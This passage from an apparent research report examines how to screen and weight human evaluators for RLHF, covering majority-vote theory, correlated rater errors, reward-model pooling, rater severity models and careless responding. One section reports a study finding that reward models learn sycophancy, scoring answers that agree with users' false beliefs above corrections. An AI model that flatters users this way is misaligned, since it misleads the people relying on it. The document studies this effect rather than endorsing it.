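A work-sample test needs known answers, which tasks that depend on taste or feeling often lack. *Knowing Your Annotator* (2023) tries to get around this for emotion annotation in videos by first having annotators track changes in brightness and in the pitch of a sound, where the correct answer is known. In a pilot, these two quick tests predicted with 80% accuracy who would annotate emotion reliably.

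### Does a general test add anything?

None of these studies gave the same workers a general cognitive test and a work sample, then checked whether adding the cognitive test predicted quality better than the work sample alone. CrowdCog comes closest with its track-record filter, but approval of unrelated past jobs is not a sample of the new job. Morinaga and colleagues compared work samples with a badge, not with a cognitive test.

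It is still possible to say what such a study would need to find. If a general test correlates with accuracy at r_g, a work sample at r_w, and the two tests with each other at r_gw, the share of variation they predict together is:

R² = (r_g² + r_w² − 2 × r_g × r_w × r_gw) / (1 − r_gw²)

Suppose the general test correlates with accuracy at .30, roughly as vocabulary did, and the work sample at .50. If the two tests correlate with each other at .40, using both raises the correlation with accuracy from .50 to only .51. If they correlate at .60, the general test adds nothing. The general test would help noticeably only if it measured something quite different from the work sample. If the two tests were uncorrelated, using both would raise the correlation with accuracy to .58.

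The work-sample figure is an assumption, and a sample of seven or ten items could easily fall below it. But a developer can lengthen a work sample by scoring people's first few real tasks, and a longer sample leaves less for a general test to add. The general test still has one practical advantage, because nobody has to write new questions and answers for every job. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) notes that commercial platforms have adopted few of the methods researchers propose for matching workers to jobs.

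### How close this work is to judging a model's answer

Counting cells, identifying birds, comparing buildings and labelling cattle mostly require careful looking, so they have little in common with judging a long chatbot answer. Transcription involves text, but a worker can copy a letter accurately without considering whether it makes sense.

Sentiment analysis is a little closer to rating chatbot answers, because workers have to notice sarcasm and context, but they read only one sentence at a time. Proofreading also involves finding faults in text, but those faults are misspellings and wrong words, whereas a chatbot's answer can be fluent and still wrong. It was also among the tasks on which Goncalves and colleagues predicted performance least accurately, and CrowdCog left it out.

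Judging relevance is the labelling task closest to evaluating AI answers. The worker reads a whole document and decides whether it meets someone's request, much as an evaluator decides whether an answer addresses the prompt. But a relevant document can be full of errors, so the vocabulary result is stronger evidence about recognising responsive answers than about recognising true ones.

Test scores do not always predict label quality, even for text, and neither do the traits often used in their place. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), political knowledge, news consumption and education did not reliably distinguish better crowd coders from worse ones. The paper attributes label quality mainly to the text and the coding rule. It had a modest sample of workers and used no reasoning test.

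In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) provide rare evidence that annotators' habits can affect a trained model. They paid crowd workers to write difficult multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages and recorded shortcuts such as working fast, copying phrases from the passage and always listing the correct answer first. Among 49 workers who took versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), scores correlated moderately with these habits. Models trained on questions from the workers who took the most shortcuts performed worse on other questions.

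The researchers divided the training data by workers' use of shortcuts, not by CRT score, so their results link test scores to the trained models only indirectly. Writing a question is also a different task from judging an answer. But their method suggests a cheaper alternative to testing, since a developer who already records how long evaluators take and what they type can look for shortcuts in those records.

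## Screening a crowd before taking a majority vote

Developers usually pool the judgements of many evaluators. Some ask several people about each answer and keep the majority verdict. Others ask only one person per answer but train the reward model on everyone's judgements. Pooling changes the value of screening, because a small difference between individuals can become a large one between groups, or disappear.

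### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how the accuracy of a majority vote depends on the number of voters. His theorem covers a choice between two options, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability, p, of choosing correctly, and the votes are independent, so one person's mistake does not make another's more likely. As voters are added, the probability of a correct majority rises toward 100% if p is above 50% and falls toward zero if p is below 50%.

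To see why, suppose two voters join an odd-sized group. They can change the result only if a single vote separated the two sides. Suppose the last original voter cast that deciding vote. The new voters correct a wrong result if that voter was wrong and they are both right, which has probability (1 − p)p². They overturn a correct result if that voter was right and they are both wrong, which has probability p(1 − p)². At p = 60%, these probabilities are 14.4% and 9.6%, so the new voters help more often than they harm. At p = 40%, the two probabilities swap.

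With 25 voters, a correct majority needs at least 13 correct votes:

P(correct majority) = Σ C(25, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(25 − k), for k from 13 to 25

C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 25 voters are right. The majority is right about 85% of the time if each voter has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 15% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

| Each voter's chance of being right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 | Majority of 101 |
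|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |
| 45% | 41% | 31% | 16% |
| 55% | 59% | 69% | 84% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 80% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The benefit of screening therefore depends on how accurate the evaluators already are. Near 50%, each extra percentage point of individual accuracy adds about four points to the accuracy of a 25-person majority vote. In the earlier fact-checking example, CRT screening raised individual accuracy by 1.2 points. The same gain would raise the vote's accuracy by nearly 5 points if individual accuracy started at 50%, by about 3 points if it started at 60%, and by practically nothing if it started at 80%.

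With more than two options, the correct answer can win with less than half the votes. It only needs more votes than each wrong answer, so a crowd whose members are right 40% of the time can still do well if their mistakes are spread across the wrong answers.

### Screening 95 online workers

In *Pre-screening workers to overcome bias amplification in online labour markets*, Vercammen, Marcoci and Burgman (2021) examined how CRT screening affects group answers. They recruited 95 people in the UK and the US through Qualtrics, a survey company. Each person completed a four-item version of the CRT, nine Raven's puzzles, nine heuristics-and-biases problems and eight syllogisms. The biases problems covered errors such as the gambler's fallacy and ignoring sample size.

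Participants judged whether the conclusion of each of eight syllogisms followed from its two premises. In four of them, logic conflicted with belief. A typical example is that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but does not follow, since many other things need water. People who accept it because they believe it show belief bias. Participants got 92% of the ordinary syllogisms right but only 36% of the belief-bias ones.

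| Test | Correlation with biases problems | Correlation with belief-bias syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| CRT | .44 | .56 |
| Raven's puzzles | .30 | .37 |

The researchers counted two correct CRT answers out of four as a pass, and 35 people passed. After they controlled for age, gender, education and intelligence (estimated from the puzzles), passing the CRT explained a further 6.6 percentage points of the variation in scores on the biases problems and 14.2 points on the belief-bias syllogisms. Some of this variation may still be due to intelligence, because nine puzzles measure it imprecisely.

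The researchers simulated groups by picking between 1 and 25 participants at random. They took the most common answer to each problem as the group's answer and broke ties at random. They repeated this 1,000 times for each group size, first with all 95 people and then with only the 35 who had passed.

Larger groups did better on the biases problems with or without screening. On the belief-bias syllogisms, increasing the group from one person to 25 lowered performance by 0.77 standard deviations without screening but raised it by 0.55 with screening.

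Individuals found the two sets of problems about equally hard, getting 40% of the biases problems and 36% of the belief-bias syllogisms right. The sets differed mainly in how the wrong answers were distributed. Most biases problems had several wrong answers, which split the mistaken votes, so the correct answer usually got the most votes. A syllogism has only two possible verdicts, so everyone who was misled voted the same way. Unscreened groups also got worse on the few biases problems where one wrong answer was the most popular.

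Because screened groups improved with size on all four belief-bias items, the people who passed must have been right more than half the time. The whole sample averaged 36%, so the other 60 participants must have averaged below 28%. Screening therefore raised average individual accuracy from 36% to above 50%, which is why the effect of group size reversed.

### How far to trust the reversal

Vercammen and colleagues set out to study only group size, and they describe the CRT analysis as exploratory. The correlations are strong enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the benefit should be confirmed in a new sample. The problems also resemble the CRT, so the test and the outcome overlap, as in the Houston experiment. Participants solved the problems rather than judging someone else's answers.

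The smooth curves for screened groups make the evidence look stronger than it is, because drawing 1,000 groups of 25 from the same 35 people mostly reuses the same people. Any two such groups share at least 15 members, and about 18 on average.

Suppose 20 of the 35 people who passed the CRT, or 57%, got a two-option item right. Groups of 25 drawn from those 35 would have a correct majority 91% of the time, but groups of 25 new people, each with a 57% chance of being right, would have one only about 77% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the 57% runs from about 41% to 72%, so the accuracy of a new set of people who passed the CRT could easily be below half.

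The overlap also makes the comparison with unscreened groups somewhat unfair. If 57% of all 95 people had been right, groups of 25 drawn from them would have had a correct majority about 80% of the time, not 91%. Screened groups reached perfect accuracy on six of the nine biases problems, while unscreened groups came close on only three. The smaller pool probably explains some of that gap. It doesn't explain the reversal on the belief-bias items, because drawing from a small pool makes groups more likely to vote the way most of its members already lean.

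Screening also requires more applicants than voters. At the study's pass rate of 37%, a developer would have to test about 68 people to find 25 voters. If 67 unscreened applicants voted instead, and each had an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority would be correct about 95% of the time. To match that, the 25 screened voters would each need to be right about 66% of the time. Screening might still cost less, because the CRT took participants just over two minutes on average and the real task may take much longer. But on questions that most of the crowd would already get right, adding voters is a serious alternative.

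Mannes and colleagues (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, found that the average judgement of three to six well-chosen experts was regularly more accurate than that of a much larger crowd. However, they selected experts rather than people who had passed a general reasoning test.

### Mistakes that voters share

Condorcet's independence condition is hard to meet, even when people vote alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes become correlated when they have common causes, such as the same misleading evidence. In AI feedback, a false answer that sounds confident could mislead many evaluators even if they never communicate.

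If each member of a panel is right 80% of the time on two thirds of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, where the wrong answer is tempting, their average accuracy is 60%. The theorem would predict about 85% for a majority vote of 25 independent voters with that accuracy, but this panel gets only about 67%, because it gets nearly all the tempting questions wrong. A thousand voters would do no better. Screening would help if it raised members' accuracy on the tempting questions above 50%, as it did with the belief-bias syllogisms.

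A common way to measure the loss is to estimate how many independent voters the group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of .1, 25 voters are equivalent to about seven independent ones. In the model of correlated voting in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), if each voter is right 60% of the time, a correlation of .1 lowers the accuracy of a 25-person majority from 85% to about 71%, and no number of extra voters would raise it above 74%. In the paper's own example, which is extreme, three language models predicted share prices, and their errors correlated at .96. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected of independent voters, so the three votes were equivalent to barely more than one independent vote.

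Screening could make the majority vote less accurate if the remaining voters tend to make the same mistakes. For example, three voters who are each 75% accurate but always make the same mistakes have a majority accuracy of 75%, while three who are each 70% accurate and make independent mistakes reach 78%.

Keck and Tang (2020), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, found a benefit from mixing ways of thinking. They told some participants to rely on intuition, usually within a few seconds, and others to reason carefully. In one experiment, 3,695 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph. Individuals who reasoned carefully were off by 32 pounds on average, and those who used intuition by 39. But the average guess of 30 people was off by 27 pounds if they had all reasoned carefully and only 20 if half had used intuition, so including less accurate people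 improved the result.

This happened because intuitive and careful guesses tended to go wrong in different ways. In another experiment, where people guessed the dates of historical events, errors correlated at .18 between two careful thinkers and at .07 between two intuitive thinkers, but at −.03 between a careful thinker and an intuitive one.

Keck and Tang's result is a reason for caution about selecting only reflective people, but it does not contradict the syllogism result. They assigned thinking styles at random and did not screen anyone. Their participants also gave numbers, so a guess that was too high could cancel one that was too low, which cannot happen with two wrong votes on a yes-or-no question. Keck and Tang expect intuitive judgements to be much less useful in tasks that require formal logic. On the belief-bias items, the people who failed the CRT mostly gave the same wrong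 verdict, so removing them removed a shared error. It is unknown whether screening does more harm than good on ordinary chatbot answers, and where there is no right answer it may also remove legitimate viewpoints.

### What pooling does to a reward model

A reward model combines evaluators' judgements in a way similar to a majority vote. If 60% of evaluators prefer the right answer, the model fits their judgements best when it scores that answer about 0.4 points above the wrong one. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a common extra step, in which developers train the model to predict the majority's label. This strengthens the majority's preference, whether it is right or wrong. With 25 independent evaluators per pair, it would raise the share of correct labels from 60% to 85% and the right answer's lead to about 1.7 points. If only 40% preferred the right answer, the same step would widen that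 answer's deficit from about 0.4 points to about 1.7.

Random errors do little damage to a reward model's ability to rank answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in randomly chosen comparisons. Swapping 10% of them lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and accuracy fell to chance only when half were swapped. The average gap between the scores of better and worse answers shrank sooner, halving in one model when about 16% of the labels were swapped and in another at about 33%. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.80 on a standard benchmark when a quarter of its training labels were random and 0.72 when three quarters were, with chance at about 0.5. An evaluator who makes erratic mistakes therefore mostly wastes money, and a developer can compensate by collecting more comparisons.

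Shared errors don't average out in this way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a simple formula for the case where stress or fatigue shifts evaluators' preferences:

change in the overall preference rate = f × δ

Here f is the share of judgements that people make in the altered state, and δ is how much that state changes the probability of choosing a given answer. If f is a fifth and δ is 15 percentage points, the overall rate of choosing that answer changes by 3 points, however many judgements the developer collects.

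They also distinguish this shift from the effect of correlation. When evaluators work in clusters, for instance for the same contractor, their errors may be correlated within each cluster even if the clusters don't all err in the same direction. The correlation then reduces precision. With a correlation of .1 within clusters of 200, a workforce of 1,000 gives about as much precision as 48 independent people. Adding different clusters improves precision but doesn't remove a bias that every cluster shares. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has directly measured such correlations among RLHF evaluators.

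Later training can enlarge a small bias. A move from 50% to 53% changes the gap between two answers' scores by only 0.12 points. But in the ideal case, training the language model on those scores multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for changing the model. At λ = 0.1, the odds would more than triple.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that if evaluators on balance favour agreeing with the user over correcting them, a reward model can learn that preference even from unlimited data. They then tested public reward models on questions where the user held a false belief, comparing 64 answers that agreed with the user with 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

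When the researchers had a language model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, adding candidates increased agreement with the user's errors on those questions but reduced it on the others. As with Condorcet's voters, whether more selection helped or hurt depended on the initial lean. The researchers suggest that some evaluators may favour agreement because they share the user's false belief. Reasoning tests might screen out some of these evaluators, but the study did not measure evaluators' abilities.

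Erratic evaluators may lean in one direction rather than err at random. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people whose harm ratings varied more within a topic also tended to give lower ratings on average (r = −.65). In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Demographic, political and psychological measures barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so the researchers doubt that simple screening would work.

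A developer can find out which kind of error is more common by giving many evaluators the same items with known answers. If the wrong verdicts are scattered across the items, more judgements will help. If they are concentrated on a few items, the developer can check whether people who pass the CRT do better on those items.

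## Preferences with no agreed right answer

Much of the feedback that developers collect concerns tone, helpfulness or values, where there is often no ground truth. Ziegler and colleagues encountered this problem in an early RLHF paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). It was worst when the two outputs being compared were similar, and low agreement among evaluators made quality control harder.

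Even carefully chosen evaluators may agree little more often than chance. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), researchers chose seven English and psychology students from 70 applicants for their good English, interest in the research and experience of reviewing short stories. Each student compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories. On average, two students preferred the same story 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. One student preferred the "reasoning" model's story in 37% of the pairs, and another preferred it in 80%.

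The researchers attribute the disagreement to differing taste rather than poor work. For six of the seven students, the overall choice closely matched their verdict on one quality, such as empathy or engagement (kappa .47 to .83). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a student who picked a favourite at random and then made the other answers fit would show the same pattern. The researchers also point to three pairs on which all seven agreed, but random choices would produce about one such pair in 60. The students could not declare a tie, so some of the disagreement may be indifference. In any case, the comparisons had no right answer, so a reasoning test could not predict which students would choose correctly.

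### What the evaluators are for

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely say what role they want evaluators to play, and distinguishes three possibilities.

In the extension model, evaluators apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, so a designer who disagrees with a verdict can overrule it. In the evidence model, evaluators supply information about something that doesn't depend on the designers, such as the right dose of a medicine or whether people in a community find a word offensive. In the authority model, evaluators have some right to settle the question because they represent the public.

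Coyne's subject is the standing of evaluators rather than cognitive tests, but the models have fairly clear implications for testing.

| Model | Example | Whom to choose | Role of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | People who judge as the designers would | Helps in working out what the designers want |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose correct? | People with relevant knowledge | Central |
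| Evidence about opinions | Is it offensive to repeat a swear word from a song? | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | Small in a sample, larger for people predicting others' views |
| Authority | Should the assistant take a side in a political controversy? | A random, representative group | None beyond understanding the question |

Under the extension model, an excellent reasoner with different tastes is less useful than an average one who shares the designers' tastes. A developer can test for shared tastes directly by comparing applicants' choices with the designers' own, which is a work-sample test. Under the authority model, the group has the right to decide only because it resembles the public. A reasoning test would undermine that right, because the group would stop resembling the public once the developer removed the low scorers.

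### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose evaluators

Coyne's main example of the extension model is InstructGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. They wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful outputs, but they also selected partly for agreement with the researchers. Coyne reports a soft cut-off of 75% agreement and considers the two aims at odds.

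The cut-off was hard to meet. In an earlier summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so some of them might have failed a similar test on that task.

The screened contractors also didn't agree with one another unusually often. They made the same choice 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second set of contractors hired from the same suppliers without the screening test. The test may still have worked as intended, because people chosen for sensitivity to different groups might notice more reasons to disagree. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on data from four fifths of their labellers and tested them on data from the rest. Accuracy was 72.4% for the labellers used in training and only slightly lower, 69.6%, for the others. The preferences therefore carried over from some labellers to others, though this doesn't show that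 they would carry over to the public.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic instead selected workers by their writing. They began with US workers on Mechanical Turk who held the platform's "Masters" badge. From the roughly 20 who had produced about 80% of the data, they kept those who wrote sophisticated and varied messages to the model. They conjectured that people who write well and hold interesting conversations are also better judges of a model's answers. They mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not filter them by agreement.

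This conjecture is close to the idea behind reasoning tests, but the researchers did not compare the chosen workers' judgement with anyone else's. They found that workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, a kappa of about .26 if chance agreement is 50%. Coyne interprets Anthropic as using the evidence model, in which a disagreement with the researchers is not automatically a mistake. But some choices were mistakes on any interpretation, as workers often preferred answers containing broken web links.

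A more recent OpenAI project, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), recruited far more widely, asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four answers to each of up to 20 value-laden questions. Participants also rated statements about what a good answer should do, from −10 to 10, and could add their own. The researchers then used language models to remove statements that were unclear, irrelevant or self-contradictory, such as a demand to be neutral and also take a side. This filter discards unusable feedback without ranking people by ability.

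The researchers turned the statements into scores and tested them on new answers. The higher-scoring answer won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, and pairs with similar scores were close to ties. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking about 75% of the time, so they described the group better than they described any one member. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four popular, compatible statements per question. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects participants' dominant views, so a dataset can lose minority preferences even if the developer excludes nobody.

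### Answers with no opinion behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that evaluators often have no preferences to report, although all these methods assume they do. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave nearly random answers when researchers asked them the same political question months apart. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway.

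Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbot answers. In PluriHarms, they rated how harmful it would be to answer a request. The researchers found pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. This was true of 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs the researchers count, and rises to about 55% when they include a wider pool of pairs.

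One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

The researchers sorted 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had rated an identical answer inconsistently:

- In 57% they judged that the person had no real preference, as with the greeting.
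- In 32% the person seemed to have constructed a preference on the spot. For example, someone gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
- In 9% the person seemed to have misread or misunderstood the task.
- The one remaining case (2%) looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

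The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the result does not show that only 2% of all recorded preferences are genuine. They also relied on their own interpretation of what each person was thinking to sort the cases.

For PluriHarms they devised a second measure, which compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of items:

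inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within a theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the same person's ratings

A ratio well below 1 means the person treats items on the same theme alike, while a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference. The finding that inconsistent annotators rate content as less harmful is based on this ratio.

The ratio could penalise good judgement. Requests on one theme can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so it is sensible to rate a safety question about self-harm at 5 and a request for instructions at 95. But an evaluator who rates both at 90 gets a lower ratio and looks more reliable. Repeated ratings of identical items are therefore better evidence of inconsistency than this ratio.

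### Low ability, a close call or no opinion

An evaluator might change a verdict for at least three reasons: they struggled to understand the answers, found them almost equally good, or did not care. A reasoning test could help with the first problem but probably not the others. People with good judgement can still lack an opinion on a question they have never considered.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, offer a simple model of consistency. An evaluator reads a share η of the items carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. Even on the carefully read items, a share δ of the repeated choices amounts to a guess. The chance of making the same choice twice is then:

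P(same choice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Someone who reads everything (η = 1) but finds 30% of the repeats too close to call (δ = 0.3) makes the same choice 85% of the time. Someone with clear preferences (δ = 0) who reads only 70% of the items (η = 0.7) does too, so consistency alone cannot distinguish them. Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small for careful people, but the ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 59% of their slight preferences, which suggests that δ can be large.

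Checking evaluators against an expert works even less well on close calls. Suppose a careful evaluator and the expert each have a 60% chance of preferring answer A. They will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while someone tossing a coin will agree with the expert 50% of the time. If the careful evaluator and the expert each have a 90% chance of preferring A, they will agree 82% of the time. Liu and colleagues calculate that, on three of four real datasets, a company would have to inspect 100 to 500 of an evaluator's choices to detect carelessness reliably, even under ideal conditions. With that much checking, the company might as well pay the expert to evaluate the answers.

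A developer can separate the explanations by varying the items and the response options. If low ability is the problem, the evaluator should also make mistakes on questions with known answers. An evaluator who struggles only with close calls should be consistent when one answer is clearly better. People with no opinion will often say so if the form lets them. Bai and colleagues applied a similar idea by leaving out comparisons in which the worker had expressed only the weakest available preference.

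The existing evidence gives little support to low ability as the main explanation for inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items. In a model of 97 PluriHarms annotators, education had almost no relationship with the inconsistency ratio (coefficient 0.008, standard error 0.009). But the listed predictors do not include a reasoning test, and the ratio has the problem described above.

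Measuring one person's consistency also takes many repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 per annotator. With 20 repeats, someone whose true consistency is 85% could easily score between about 70% and 100%. Twenty repeats are enough to catch people who answer at random, but not to rank everyone else.

### The rationality parameter

Researchers can also build reliability into the reward model. The usual way is to add a parameter β (beta) to the Bradley-Terry formula, giving what they call a Boltzmann model of choice:

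P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r_A − r_B))

The parameter β sets how closely choices follow the difference in scores. When β is 0, the evaluator chooses at random, and when it is very large, the evaluator almost always picks the higher-scoring answer. The table covers the case where A scores one point higher. The last column assumes the evaluator makes the second choice independently of the first.

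| β | Chooses A | Makes the same choice twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |

Researchers call β the rationality parameter, but it need not be related to performance on rationality tests. An evaluator who was reliably swayed by the same flattering answers as everyone else would have a high β, because the answers' scores would reflect that shared bias.

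The formula also shows why it is hard to tell an unreliable evaluator from a close call. The probability depends only on the product of β and the score gap, so a β of 0.5 with a gap of 2 gives the same 73% as a β of 1 with a gap of 1. To estimate β for each person, researchers have to assume that everyone judges by the same underlying scores. If most evaluators like short answers and one prefers long ones, that person will look unreliable, even if he would make every choice the same way again.

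Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary β from one comparison to the next. A language model reads the question, both answers and the human's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. They then set:

β = 1 / (1 + e^−k(θ − D))

Here θ is the level of suspected bias at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for instance, a choice with a 20% probability of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% probability gets 0.05. At the start of training, when both answers have the same score, each comparison moves the scores in proportion to its β. One choice with a 20% probability of bias would then outweigh three with an 80% probability by 0.95 to 0.15.

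The researchers tested this on about 29,000 problems designed to provoke cognitive biases, using simulated human feedback in which three quarters of the choices favoured the biased answer. The original language model gave the right answer 42% of the time. Training with a fixed β of 1 lowered this to 2%, while training with a variable β raised it to 68%.

This large improvement depends on the judge's accuracy, because the judge was in effect overruling most of the simulated evaluators. For the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the gain over a fixed β was more than 80 percentage points. For the four types it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most 1 point.

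Each problem in this experiment had a correct or least biased answer that the researchers could check against. They also used such answers to tune θ and k. Neither is possible for a preference between a formal reply and a chatty one, because it has no such answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model reinterpret what people say they want. Their defence is that they do so only where psychologists have long documented that people choose less rationally, but that defence would not cover matters of taste.

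### Harsh and lenient raters

When evaluators give marks instead of comparing answers, some will be harsher than others. Psychologists who study exam marking have long corrected for this with the many-facet Rasch model, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to AI outputs. For two neighbouring marks, such as 5 and 6, the model says:

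log(P(higher mark) / P(lower mark)) = quality − strictness of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold

The threshold is how hard it is to get from the lower mark to the higher one. It can differ between raters, since some avoid the ends of the scale. Suppose a summary has an even chance of getting a 6 rather than a 5 from an average rater. If the rater is one unit more severe, the odds fall by a factor of 2.7 and the chance drops to 27%. If raters have judged enough of the same material, the model can estimate their severity and remove it from the quality scores.

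Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analyzed scores that 15 raters had given to news summaries for an OpenAI project. Three of the raters tended to be severe and three lenient. The model T5 had the highest raw average of the AI systems. After correction for rater severity and leniency, two models trained with human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the summaries written by people. One of the two had apparently lost marks because severe raters had judged it.

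The new ranking is tentative, and the researchers describe their work as a proof of concept. They had to fit a separate model for each system, so the corrected scores may not share a common scale.

Severity doesn't imply a lack of ability, because a severe rater can still put answers in exactly the right order. If severity lowers two answers' scores equally, it has no effect on a choice between them. The correction therefore lets a developer keep a rater whom a simple agreement check might have excluded. But like the Boltzmann model, it assumes that everyone is measuring the same quality. A rater who dislikes jokes will look severe if most of the answers contain jokes.

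Neither team linked its estimates to a cognitive test. Horter and colleagues simulated their evaluators, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report no test scores for the 15 raters. Researchers could easily test for a link by giving evaluators a CRT and a shared set of comparisons, estimating β for each person and correlating it with their CRT scores. They would also need to show each person some pairs twice to distinguish unusual taste from unreliability.

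### Whose preferences a test removes

There is a reasonable case for screening evaluators even when the task is largely a matter of taste. Someone who can't follow a long answer has no informed preference about it. Judgements of helpfulness also usually depend partly on facts, as the broken links showed, and a careful reader is more likely to notice a false claim in a pleasantly worded answer. People who say they value honesty presumably want evaluators who can recognise it.

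The case against screening evaluators with a test is that it also changes whose preferences are counted. Average CRT scores differed widely between universities in Frederick's original study, so a high cut-off would fill a panel with people from selective ones. If their tastes differ from other people's, the model may learn a preference that most people don't hold. Suppose a population has two equally large groups, and 65% of one group and 30% of the other prefer formal answers, which is 47.5% overall. If 60% of the first group and 30% of the second pass the test, the first group will make up two thirds of the panel, and a majority of the panel, 53%, will prefer formal answers.

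Weighting people by reliability is gentler, but has a similar effect. If a group makes up 30% of the evaluators and the developer gives its members half weight for being less consistent, its share of the influence falls to about 18%. The lower weight would be justified if the inconsistency came from careless reading, but harder to defend if the group had faced more close choices, for example because neither answer suited its members. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting of this kind produces a better reward model.

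A narrow panel may also be worse at finding facts. Coyne points out that people in different situations notice different harms, so even a developer who wants only evidence has a reason to recruit widely. But a company choosing its own product's tone has no obvious duty to represent everyone, and can select people who share its taste as long as it doesn't present the result as the public's view.

Coyne proposes splitting the feedback into separate questions and choosing evaluators separately for each. For a medical answer, a developer could require medical knowledge from the people who check the dose, and ask a representative sample whether the answer is offensive. This would cost more than collecting a single overall rating. Someone would also have to decide how much each question should count when an answer is accurate but offensive, which can't be determined with a reasoning test.

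## Other explanations for a link between test scores and feedback quality

Higher test scores can go with better judgements even if reasoning ability has no effect on the judging. Someone who rushes through a study will do badly on both the test and the task, and someone who asks a chatbot for help may do well on both. Arithmetic skill and practice are other possible confounds, or third factors that can create or hide a link between two measures. Researchers can also miss a real link because their tests are too short, their participants too alike or their samples too small.

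### Careless workers

Suppose that reasoning ability has no effect on judging, but a share p of workers click without reading and score d standard deviations below everyone else on both the test and the task. The correlation between the two scores will then be:

r = p(1 − p)d² / (1 + p(1 − p)d²)

With d = 1, a correlation of .09 appears if 11% of workers are careless, and .15 if 22% are. Both shares are realistic. *More than just noise* (Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan, 2026) puts the usual rate at 8% to 12%, and 11.3% of the 1,112 Turkish university students it surveyed missed an item that told them to tick "Neutral". In *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures* (Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues, 2023), 22% of 386 online participants gave at least one impossible or highly improbable answer. A typical item of this kind asks whether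 people competed in the 1917 Summer Olympics, which never took place. Carelessness alone could therefore produce a correlation like the .154 that Roitero and colleagues found between CRT scores and discernment, although their gold questions should have removed many careless workers.

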